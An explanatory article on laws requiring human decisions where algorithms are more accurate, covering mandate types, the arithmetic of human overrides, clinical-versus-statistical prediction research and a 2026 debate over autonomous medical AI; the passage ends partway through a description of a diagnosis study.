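# The measured cost of requiring human decisions where algorithms are more accurate

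## What it means to reserve a decision to a person, and how the cost is measured

A decision mandate is a law or binding rule that requires a person to make a decision, to approve it, or to be able to reverse it. Such rules govern medical diagnosis, bail and sentencing, insurance, credit, hiring and police work. Some, like the licensing of doctors, are much older than computers, while legislators have written others in the last few years with artificial intelligence in mind. Many of these decisions rest on a prediction, such as whether a shadow on an image is a tumour or whether a defendant will come back to court. Psychologists have compared professionals with statistical formulas on such predictions since the middle of the twentieth century, and on many of them the formula, or more recently the AI system, is right more often. In this debate, "algorithm" can mean anything from a points table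 to a neural network. Where the algorithm is more accurate, a mandate leads to more wrong decisions. How many more depends on exactly what the rule requires of the person, and people who argue about keeping "a human in the loop" often have different rules in mind.

In spring 2026, New York's public hospital system, the largest in the United States, was considering replacing some radiologists with AI, Semafor reported in *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). Its chief executive, Mitchell Katz, wanted AI to read breast-cancer screening images first, with radiologists checking only the abnormal findings, according to *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*. State regulations stand in the way, and Katz asked other hospital chiefs whether they should press to change them. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health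 department, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful, AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reported. Katz argued partly from savings, which leaves open whether the AI reads images better than the radiologists do. If it does, requiring radiologists to make the decision would lead to some missed cancers and needless recalls. The number would depend on whether radiologists may see the AI's reading before deciding, which the word "required" doesn't specify.

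### Four kinds of mandate

The strictest mandate bans any use of the algorithm for the decision, even as advice, so the person decides alone. Illinois enacted such a ban in August 2025. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act forbids licensed therapists to let AI detect a client's emotions or mental state. The act also bars AI from making therapeutic decisions independently and from conducting therapy with clients.

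A milder rule lets an algorithm recommend a decision, which a person can then accept or replace. California has such a rule for health insurance. Since January 2025, an insurer's software may not deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. A licensed physician or other competent licensed professional must make that decision after reviewing the patient's own history, and may consult the software's output. The prohibition does not cover approvals, so software can still approve claims without a person.

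The best-known final say is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the general law on AI that entered into force in 2024. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The article does not require them to look at every case. It does not apply yet, so nobody can have measured its effect on the accuracy of decisions in Europe. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit and policing. For AI in products already regulated by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A system on the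 market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but those who supply or use systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The main difference between required approval and a final say like Article 14's is that under required approval an output has no effect until someone confirms it, while under a final say it can take effect unless someone steps in. Article 14 also requires approval for remote biometric identification, which matches a face or another bodily trait against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with an exception for some police and border uses. Under the Illinois act, AI may draft treatment plans, but a licensed therapist must review and approve them.

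Requiring a person to approve a decision does not determine how closely they check it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, told computer scientists and psychologists that university examination rules required a person to check an AI's grading, then gave them 20 minutes to check 82 graded answers, or under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Someone in that position has formal authority over the grades but may have little effective authority, meaning actual influence on what grade a student gets.

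Human review on request is the least demanding mandate. The algorithm decides, and a person reconsiders the case if the one affected asks. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains this mandate. The article, which GDPR.eu reproduces as *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply where the automated decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it, or where the person has explicitly consented. An organisation relying on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the result. So an online lender whose customer has agreed to automation can let software refuse the loan,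 as long as a person reconsiders the refusal when asked.

Outside the exceptions, Article 22 can be read either as a prohibition or as a right that each individual must invoke. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) explains why the choice has far-reaching consequences for companies and the people they decide about. If Article 22 is a prohibition, an organisation has to involve a person in every decision it covers from the start, either by giving them the final say or by requiring their approval. If it is a right, the organisation may automate all these decisions and wait for objections, so the article amounts to review on request. Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes it both ways in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, stating that people have a right not to be subject to such decisions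 and that automated processing is permitted only under the exceptions.

In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring firm SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not anybody invokes it. The court also held that calculating a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score, so a bank employee who merely passes the score along does not take the decision outside the article. The prohibition was never in much doubt for police and criminal-justice authorities, because the parallel article in their directive, reproduced in the consolidated text *Automated individual decision-making* (2020), requires member states to prohibit adverse, fully automated decisions unless a law authorises them with safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention.

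Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed loosening it in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, but a draft compromise among the member states dropped that proposal, as the digital-rights network EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus*. On 1 July 2026, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) wrote that the package was still going through the legislative process, after disagreement had delayed a vote due in June.

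### The accuracy gap and the cost of the final say

Measuring the cost of any of these rules requires three accuracy figures for the same set of cases: the algorithm's alone (A), the person's alone (P), and the person's when they see the algorithm's advice before deciding (T, for together). The accuracy gap is A − P, and the cost of the final say is A − T. When accuracy means the share of decisions that turn out right, both are in percentage points.

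A ban puts the person alone where the algorithm alone could have been, so it costs the accuracy gap. A final say replaces the algorithm alone with a person who has its advice, and costs A − T. The two are linked, since the gap is the sum of what advice adds to the person and what the person then takes away from the algorithm:

A − P = (T − P) + (A − T)

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, gives the example of an experiment in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. The AI was therefore 18 percentage points more accurate than people alone. Its advice closed 14 points of that gap, and the remaining 4 are the cost of giving people the final say.

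Using the wrong one of these figures misstates the cost of a rule several times over. Someone who objects to giving people the final say because the software beats them by 18 points is citing the cost of a ban on the software. The opposite mistake is also common. People with AI did 14 points better than people without it, which supports a final say if the alternative is a ban. If the alternative is to let the algorithm decide, the same experiment counts against a final say, because people with AI did 4 points worse than the algorithm alone. The baseline for a ban can also change. Where no legislature would allow full automation, lifting the ban would lead to a final say, so the ban costs T − P, or 14 points rather than 18.

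Both costs can also be negative. The same researchers used the same experimental design with photographs of birds, which people identified better than the AI did.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI | Accuracy gap | Cost of the final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 18 points | 4 points |
| Bird photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% | −8 points | −17 points |

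People and AI together identified birds more accurately than either did alone, which researchers call complementarity. A rule giving people the final say would gain 17 points over the AI alone, and banning the AI would lose 9 of those points.

The original experiment shows how far the 4 points can be relied on. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) recruited 225 online workers and put about 25 in each condition of each task. The hotel reviews came from an existing collection in which half were genuine and half were written by paid workers who had never stayed at the hotel, so the right answers were known. The researchers used mock answers instead of a working AI. They drew the reviews at random for each participant but kept the number of mistakes in these answers the same for everyone, at 8 in 30 reviews. Seven of the 8 were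 in two small groups, very short reviews and reviews with many exclamation marks. The researchers told participants that the AI was 90% accurate. They reported that people alone scored 56%, a point higher than the later review gives and not far above chance.

Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw a warning on reviews from the two weak groups, which gave the AI's accuracy on that type of review. Only the participants who saw warnings did significantly better than people alone, and the interval for their improvement was 6 to 22 points. Its midpoint is 14, which is the difference between 55% and 69%, so the 69% most likely belongs to them. If so, the 4-point cost applies to people who had the final say and unusually good advice, and people who saw only the AI's answers probably lost more. The sample is also small. The interval implies a standard error of a little over 2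 points on each group's average, so a 4-point shortfall is about as large as chance could plausibly produce. The example illustrates how the quantities are related, but it is a poor basis for estimating what a final say costs in a hospital or a court.

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. There is therefore much more evidence about the cost of giving people the final say than about the cost of requiring their approval or offering human review on request.

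### When overrides help

A person with the final say changes accuracy only by departing from the algorithm's recommendation, that is, by overriding it. For yes-or-no decisions a short calculation shows when this helps. Let q be the share of all cases that the person overrides, and let w be the share of those overrides in which the algorithm was wrong. Cases the person leaves alone come out as they would have anyway. On the overridden cases the algorithm would have been right in a share 1 − w. The person gives the opposite answer, and so is right in a share w. The change in accuracy is

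q × [w − (1 − w)] = q(2w − 1)

which is positive only when w exceeds one half. Suppose a person overrides 20% of cases and the algorithm was wrong in 40% of those. In every hundred cases there are 20 overrides, of which 8 correct a mistake and 12 create one. Accuracy falls by 4 points.

This condition is hard to meet because the algorithm is usually right. If a person overrides at random, the share of overrides that land on errors equals the algorithm's error rate. The AI in the hotel task errs in 27% of cases, so random overriding gives w = 27%. A person who reaches 40% overrides errors at about 1.5 times the chance rate, which shows real skill at spotting the AI's mistakes, but still lowers accuracy. The condition gets harder to meet as the algorithm improves. To break even, overrides must land on errors five times as often as chance when the error rate is 10%, and ten times as often when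 it is 5%.

Different values of q and w can produce the same loss, so although the loss in the worked example matches the loss from giving people the final say on hotel reviews, we can't infer that participants overrode a fifth of the AI's answers. A person who overrides 10% of cases with w = 30% loses 4 points, and so does one who overrides 40% with w = 45%. The first rarely overrides the AI and is usually wrong when they do, while the second overrides it often and is right almost half the time. An employer would want to deal with them differently, and would need to record both q and w to tell them apart.

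With more than two possible answers, the threshold is even higher, because a person can correctly reject the algorithm's answer and then choose another wrong one. If the person's replacement is right in a share r of the cases where the algorithm was wrong, overrides improve accuracy only when w, the share of overrides where the algorithm was wrong, exceeds 1/(1 + r), or about 56% for r = 80%. The participants' 17-point gain in the bird task is more striking because they had ten species to choose from.

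The calculation also shows that review on request can lower accuracy by at most q, which is small when few people ask. If 5 applicants in 100 request a review and reviewers reverse 2 of the decisions, accuracy falls by at most 2 points, and with w = 40% it falls by 0.4 points.

The calculation so far has counted all errors equally, though people seldom see them as equally bad. In cancer screening, a missed tumour is worse than a needless recall. Suppose it is four times as bad. When a radiologist overrides the AI's "clear" and recalls the patient, a correct override avoids 4 units of harm and a mistaken one adds 1, so these overrides reduce harm on average if w, the share that are correct, exceeds 1/5. When the radiologist clears a patient whom the AI would have recalled, a correct override avoids 1 unit and a mistaken one adds 4, so w must exceed 4/5. In general, if a miss is k times as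 bad as a false alarm, the thresholds are 1/(1 + k) for recalling a patient and k/(1 + k) for clearing one. Suppose the 20 overrides in the earlier example of a hundred cases, 8 of them correct, were all recalls. They would still lower accuracy by 4 percentage points, but the patients would be better off, because the overrides would catch 8 cancers, equivalent in harm to 32 false alarms, while causing only 12 false alarms.

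This gives defenders of the final say a fair reply to any study that counts only right and wrong answers, but the people who configure an algorithm can build the same weights into it by having it recall everybody whose estimated risk is above 20%. If its estimates are sound, the patients it clears have on average less than a 20% chance of cancer, and a radiologist who wants to recall some of them has to find a subgroup whose chance is higher than that. That takes either a better reading of the image or information the software never received, such as something the patient mentioned. A radiologist can therefore look much more useful next to an algorithm whose developers set its cut-off for plain accuracy than next to one whose cut-off reflects these weights.

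### Two other units

Many studies report a measure other than the percentage of right decisions. For risk scores and diagnostic tools, it is often the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the condition than to a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUC describes how well the tool ranks cases before anyone picks a cut-off, so an AUC of 0.73 does not mean that 73% of decisions were right. A tool with a good AUC can still produce poor decisions if the cut-off is badly chosen.

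Reviews that pool experiments with different outcomes often put the results on a common scale using a standardized effect size called Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a slight correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, a difference of 4 points is a g of 0.4. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the same difference is a g of 0.8, so you can't convert g back into a number of wrong decisions without knowing the standard deviation.

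## The case for letting the more accurate method decide

Some people oppose requiring human decisions where a formula is more accurate, because patients, defendants or applicants bear the consequences of the extra wrong decisions. They claim that formulas are usually more accurate than professionals, and at worst equally accurate, and that a professional who sees a formula's answer and has the final say will still tend to do worse than the formula alone. Most of the evidence they have gathered since the 1920s concerns the first claim. The second rests on fewer studies and on an argument about "broken legs", which are rare facts that a professional knows and the formula leaves out.

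### Collecting information and combining it

The classic statement of the view is *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota. Meehl distinguished the kind of information used in a prediction, such as test scores, a criminal record or an interviewer's impressions, from the method of combining it. A professional can weigh any of this information in their head, which Meehl called clinical prediction, or a fixed rule can combine it, which is actuarial or mechanical prediction. The rule may be a regression equation, a table or a simple count of favourable factors. Meehl asked only which method predicts better from the same facts.

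Letting a formula decide doesn't require discarding professionals' observations. A formula can include a skilled clinician's rating, or a nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn", as Grove and Meehl (1996) point out in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. They cite a 1941 study by Wittman, who built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some items were fairly objective, such as how long the psychosis had lasted. Others were psychiatrists' interpretations, including whether a patient's character was more "anal" or "oral" in Freud's sense. Wittman set the weights by judgment, based on earlier studies. Across the five grades of outcome, the scale was right for about 81% of the 343 patients, and the psychiatric staff for about 45%. The scale relied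 heavily on the staff's impressions, so those impressions were evidently useful, but the staff combined them badly.

Professionals can use both methods, but they have to choose between them when the two disagree about one person. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school can't both admit and reject the applicant. A law that gives a person the final say makes that choice in advance, in favor of the human prediction. Grove and Meehl accept, for research, the common reply that there is nothing to argue about because professionals use both methods. In research, clinical experience suggests ideas and statistics test them.

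### What the comparisons found

The earliest comparison Grove and Meehl know of is from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 people paroled from Illinois prisons. Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were favourable in each case, without weighting them. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable fraction of cases undecided. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades after interviewing them and seeing their personality, interest and aptitude test results. An equation with only two inputs, an aptitude score and the high-school record, was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

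Meehl found about 20 such studies by 1954, and in every one the statistical method did at least as well as the professionals. He had scored one for the clinicians, but a later correction of its statistics made it a tie. His book provoked many more comparisons, and Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 of them in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). The outcomes ranged from medical diagnoses to parole violations and business failures. The researchers included only studies that tested both methods on the same people and gave the professionals at least as much information as the formula. In most studies the professionals had more. For each study, the researchers took the median difference between the two methods and called it substantial if it was at least as large as the difference between getting 50% and 60% of predictions right.

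Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the professionals were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The count that Grove and Meehl published in advance (64 studies for the formula, 64 ties and 8 for the clinician) matches the ends of those ranges that favour the formula most. At the other ends, the formula won about twice as many studies as the professionals, rather than eight times as many, even though the professionals usually had extra information. Grove and Meehl looked for a field in which clinicians do better, but found nothing that the eight exceptions had in common. Experience and years of training made little difference either. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that meeting someone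 face to face gives a professional the edge.

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir et al., 2006) looked only at predictions by mental-health practitioners. It drew 92 effect sizes from 67 studies across 56 years of research. Statistical methods were somewhat more accurate overall, and 13% more accurate in the most stringent set of studies, which had 48 effect sizes. The advantage varied with what was being predicted, the type of formula and how much information the practitioners and the formulas had. This agrees with the earlier synthesis, but the two probably share many studies, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

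About half the studies in the larger synthesis were ties, by the count most favourable to formulas. Grove and Meehl score ties for the formula because it is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that deciding by case conference at a veterans' hospital cost taxpayers at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Saving money is a reason to prefer the formula, but banning it in the tied studies would have reduced accuracy little or not at all. The syntheses also compare the formula alone with the person alone, so they measure the accuracy lost by banning the formula, not the accuracy lost by giving a person the final say.

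### Objections from individual cases

Professionals often object that statistics describe groups, while they have to decide about a unique person. Grove and Meehl answer with a patient who asks how often a risky operation works and how many people die of it. The patient would not be satisfied if the surgeon replied that percentages don't matter because every patient is unique. Grove and Meehl also imagine a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette who may choose between a revolver with one live round and one with five. The odds matter even though the prisoner will play only once. They concede that it is hard to decide which rate to use, because a person belongs to many groups, each with its own rate of the outcome, but the professional faces the same difficulty.

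Another objection is that clinicians want to change what happens to people, not just predict it. Grove and Meehl reply that choosing a treatment already involves predicting that it is more likely than the alternatives to lead to a good outcome, and one can ask how accurate that prediction is.

Grove and Meehl are harshest about clinicians who accept the results for others but not for themselves. Suppose 20 studies tested five clinicians each, and only one or two of the hundred beat the formula. A clinician with no record of their own predictions has little reason to think they belong in the top one or two percent. They could easily find out by having someone tally hits and misses on decisions the clinic makes anyway. Grove and Meehl also see this as an ethical matter, and find it strange to call it unethical to use a formula validated on similar patients elsewhere while making grave decisions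 every day based on experience that nobody has checked.

### The broken leg

A more serious objection is that a person may know something the formula doesn't include. Meehl raised this objection in 1954 and returned to it with Dawes and Faust in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), a short article in *Science* that remains the most cited argument for using formulas.

"Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment" (1989) sets two conditions for a fair comparison between a formula and human judgment. Both must use the same data, and researchers must test the formula on new cases, because a formula fitted to one group of patients partly reflects chance patterns in that group. By then, nearly 100 studies in the social sciences had compared the two methods, and in virtually all of them the formula equalled or surpassed human judgment.

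Their first explanation is that a formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts, while a person's judgment shifts with fatigue, recent cases and the order in which the facts arrive. A properly built formula also weights each fact by how well it predicts the outcome. Professionals find those weights hard to learn because they often never discover how a case turned out. A clinician who predicts violence, for example, may see the patient confined and never learn whether the prediction was right. Professionals also see an unrepresentative set of people. Someone who meets only patients with a disorder may notice that a trait is common among them but not that it is equally common among everyone else.

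There can still be exceptions. Suppose a formula predicts very accurately whether a man will go to the cinema each week. If we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. The broken leg is private information, a fact that the person knows and the algorithm wasn't given. The algorithm's designers couldn't have listed every such fact beforehand, because too many things might keep someone at home. On its face, this is a good argument for giving a person the final say.

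Dawes, Faust and Meehl reason that if professionals can recognise "broken legs", the rare exceptions a formula misses, they should do better than the formula when they can see its conclusion and depart from it. The few studies that had tested this found the opposite. In one, Leli and Filskov asked clinicians to identify brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A decision rule, tested on new cases, was right 83% of the time.

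| Clinicians | Decision rule alone | Clinicians alone | Clinicians shown the rule's conclusion | Accuracy gap | Cost of the final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 83% | 63% | 68% | 20 points | 15 points |
| Experienced | 83% | 58% | 75% | 25 points | 8 points |

Both groups did better when they saw the rule's conclusion, but neither became as accurate as the rule. How much they improved seemed to depend on how much they relied on it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who can override a rule find too many exceptions to it, so they introduce more mistakes than they correct.

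A made-up example shows how this can happen even to somebody who never misses a real exception. Suppose a formula is right in 90 cases out of 100, and two of its ten errors are broken legs. A clinician spots both, but also overrides the formula in other cases that look just as exceptional and aren't. The formula is wrong in only about 8% of those. With two such false exceptions, the clinician still gains a little by overriding all four cases. With three, accuracy falls below 90%, and with six it is down to about 87%. The clinician may remember only the two successes, because broken legs are memorable and the false exceptions go unnoticed unless somebody keeps count.

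The cinema example is also unusually favourable to human judgement, because anyone can see a cast and its effect on going out is nearly certain. A parole officer's feeling that a prisoner has changed is hard to verify, and nobody knows how strongly such feelings predict behaviour. Most exceptions that professionals want to make are closer to the parole officer's.

Still, the argument depends on how people use discretion, and they might learn to use it better. Dawes, Faust and Meehl suggest that clinicians who overrode the formula more sparingly might outperform it, but say that nobody had studied this adequately. The few studies they had also gave clinicians little chance to bring in outside facts. A test that gives clinicians and the formula the same information can show that clinicians overrule the formula too readily, but not how well they would do when they have relevant facts that the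 formula lacks.

### The same argument for medicine in 2026

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion essay by Ezekiel Emanuel (a bioethicist and former White House health adviser), Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. The essay repeats Meehl's argument with large language models in place of equations. Meehl left collecting information to professionals if they were good at it, but the essay includes it among the tasks that AI may soon do better.

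Its starting premise is that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks:

- getting the relevant information from a patient
- listing the possible diagnoses
- choosing tests
- prescribing treatment in line with guidelines
- managing chronic diseases

The authors base this on studies published since January 2024. They add that the gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose their own skills. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) gives their example of this "deskilling", endoscopists who had worked with AI-assisted colonoscopy.

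The authors also write that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it does better than people and AI together. A doctor who is there to catch the AI's errors is therefore "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance." They apply this both to a doctor "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, and to one "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. They attribute it partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject or underweight an algorithm's advice even when it is known to be more accurate. According to Medical Economics, they report that about 75% of studies on the subject find this aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Deskilling would make the problem worse, because doctors who lose the ability to diagnose also become less able to notice a wrong diagnosis.

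Emanuel argued in an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce an error than remove one. At that error rate, a doctor's overrides would have to fall on the AI's mistakes 500 times as often as chance to fix as many errors as they introduce. But the total harm doesn't necessarily grow as the AI improves, because doctors who override one case in a thousand can't lower accuracy by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Overrides would seriously damage a nearly perfect system only if doctors kept making them often, so the argument depends heavily on algorithm aversion persisting.

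The main support for the premise is a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, adding a person lowered performance where the AI had been better and raised it where the person had been better. This average is a reason to expect the same pattern in the next task, though there may be exceptions. The authors also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than medical AI alone. That finding is weaker than the conclusion they draw from it, because if the team merely matches the AI, the doctor adds cost and delay but doesn't worsen the care.

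Emanuel and Baker-Butler think the stakes are high because doctors already make so many mistakes. In a reply to a critic, published in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), they cite an estimate of about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. They compare keeping doctors involved to preferring human drivers with automatic safety features over self-driving cars, which they say would kill fewer people. Robert Wachter, a doctor, agrees that AI will often be better at diagnosis and treatment but thinks Emanuel and Baker-Butler neglect the other things doctors do for patients. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the American Medical Association also insists that "physicians have to be in the loop".

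The forecast is more cautious than the headlines about it. It is that superior autonomous AI "will likely be ready" for real cognitive tasks in "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030. Emanuel and Baker-Butler's September article on the subject also limits the claim in its title, *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*. Systems that are ready by then may still not be in use. Emanuel told Southwick that nobody has yet settled how regulators should clear them, who is liable for their mistakes or how to pay for their work.

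The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, and that doctors matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, including on an intermittent heart-rhythm disorder and on cases with atypical features. It also acknowledges that language models still behave unpredictably in adversarial tests, and it leaves surgery, childbirth and other physical work to people. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay also makes an exception of radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there. By that reasoning, radiology is one of the weaker places to begin removing the doctor, although New York's hospital chief wanted to start there.

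Two of the four authors stand to profit if regulators accept the argument. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which provides primary care online using AI. His father, Vinod Khosla, is a venture capitalist with stakes in both Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. These interests are a reason to look closely at how the authors chose their evidence, though they don't make the argument wrong. The authors dismiss a synthesis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet the experiments in Vaccaro's review are older still, published between 2020 and mid-2023. A possible defence is that the review is about how people treat advice, which may change more slowly than the models do. But better models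 may also give better explanations or indicate when their answers are uncertain, and people might then override them more wisely.

### What has to be true for the argument to work

All these authors assume an outcome that somebody can observe and score. The scoring can be biased even in a simple case such as Wittman's study, where a staff meeting judged how well each patient had recovered. Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's earlier predictions influenced its judgments. That bias would have favoured the psychiatrists, but bias could as easily favour an algorithm, for instance if doctors grade an AI's treatment plan by how closely it follows a guideline. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji, a physician responding to the *JAMA* essay, warns against treating high scores on such steps as proof of good care. He cites a randomized trial in Kenyan primary-care clinics, where an AI system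 that advised clinicians improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans but made no difference to how often treatment failed. The trial did not test AI working alone, but it does show that better written diagnoses and plans may not improve patients' outcomes.

Someone must also have tested the algorithm on the kind of case it will decide. Grove and Meehl think professionals exaggerate the risk that a formula will fail in a new setting. If a formula beat clinicians by 20% in several studies and lost half of that advantage in a new clinic, it would still be ahead, and the clinic could check by comparing predictions with outcomes for a couple of years. That check works only where the outcome becomes known whatever the decision, which isn't the case for parole. Burgess could observe only the prisoners the board had released, so he couldn't test his count of 21 factors on those it kept in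 prison, who may have differed in ways that no file recorded. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Medical AI that succeeds with simulated patients may not do as well with real ones, who forget things, leave things out and don't know which symptom matters. Emanuel and Baker-Butler respond with a study of 461 real visits in which an AI did better than doctors who could see its recommendations. That is the right kind of evidence, though it covers only some of the tasks they have in mind.

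The hardest condition to check is that the algorithm's target matches the purpose of the decision. Grove and Meehl are right that choosing an action involves predicting its effects, but a prediction doesn't determine which effects should count, or how much. A dental school may want both students who will pass their exams and graduates who will work in towns without a dentist. If the school's equation predicts only grades, the second aim is an omitted payoff, meaning a legitimate aim that the algorithm's target leaves out. A committee that turns down a likely high scorer in favour of someone from one of those towns will then appear in the data as a less accurate predictor, even when it has made the better choice for the school.

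## The case that people and algorithms decide better together

Many defenders of human involvement argue that a person improves the results even when the algorithm has the right objective. Their main reason is that people have information the algorithm lacks and make different mistakes, so the two together could do better than either alone. They also see the person as a safeguard against rare, novel or systematic failures, which may not show up in an average accuracy figure.

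### Why different errors help

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days each patient will stay. An algorithm's predictions are typically off by 3 days and a ward nurse's by 4 (these are standard deviations), and neither tends to guess too high or too low. If their errors are unrelated, one will often guess too high where the other guesses too low, so averaging the two predictions cancels part of both errors. The simple average is typically off by 2.5 days, which is better than the algorithm alone. The best weights, 64% for the algorithm and 36% for the nurse, reduce the error to 2.4 days.

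The gain depends on those weights and on how far the errors coincide. Let v be the weight on the nurse's prediction and ρ the correlation between the two sets of errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The typical error of the combination is the square root of

16v² + 9(1 − v)² + 24ρv(1 − v)

| Correlation of errors | Best weights | Equal weights | 80% weight on the nurse |
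|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 days | 2.50 days | 3.26 days |
| 0.5 | 2.88 days | 3.04 days | 3.54 days |
| 0.75 | 3.00 days | 3.28 days | 3.67 days |

The algorithm alone is off by 3 days, so only three of these nine combinations improve on it. When the nurse's and algorithm's errors have a correlation of 0.75, the best weight for the nurse's estimate is zero. The correlation is lower when the nurse knows something the algorithm doesn't, such as that a patient's daughter can't take him home until Friday, and higher when both work from the same chart. In the last column, the nurse has the final say and moves only a fifth of the way towards the algorithm's number. The result is worse than the algorithm alone even when their errors are unrelated.

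The nurse can add less when the algorithm is better. If the algorithm's typical error falls to 1 day, the best possible combination has a typical error of 0.97 days and gives the nurse's prediction about 6% of the weight. Giving it more than 12% makes the combination less accurate than the algorithm alone.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) contains a similar result for a person who weighs everything correctly. Seeing the AI's answer can never make such a person less accurate, so any loss must come from weighing the answer badly. The answer helps less the more its information overlaps with the person's. Real people rarely know the right weights, because they seldom know how good the AI is at the task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that such people can still be sure of doing better than if they ignored the AI, provided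 its predictions track the truth at least a little and its errors are unrelated to theirs or tend the opposite way. They do this by giving a small weight to whatever part of the AI's prediction they couldn't have guessed from their own. If the errors tend the same way, the guarantee holds only when the AI is good enough, or the person poor enough, to make up for the overlap. Byun and Wilder then compared the errors of people and large language models on forecasting and social-science benchmarks, and found that they did tend the same way. Telling a model to concentrate on factors that others might have missed weakened the correlation but didn't reliably remove it.

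### The Max Planck study of diagnosis

In medicine there is good evidence that doctors and AI make different mistakes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians practise on each other's cases, and 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had entered there. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for a ranked list of the five most likely diagnoses.

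Software converted every answer to a standard medical code, so that synonyms counted as one diagnosis. Each diagnosis earned 1 point for ranking first on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight for the accuracy of the doctor or model that made the list, which they had estimated on a separate fifth of the cases. If a model with weight 1 lists pneumonia first and a lung clot second, and a doctor with weight 0.8 lists the clot first and doesn't list pneumonia, then pneumonia gets 1 point and the clot gets 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, so the pair's answer is the clot.

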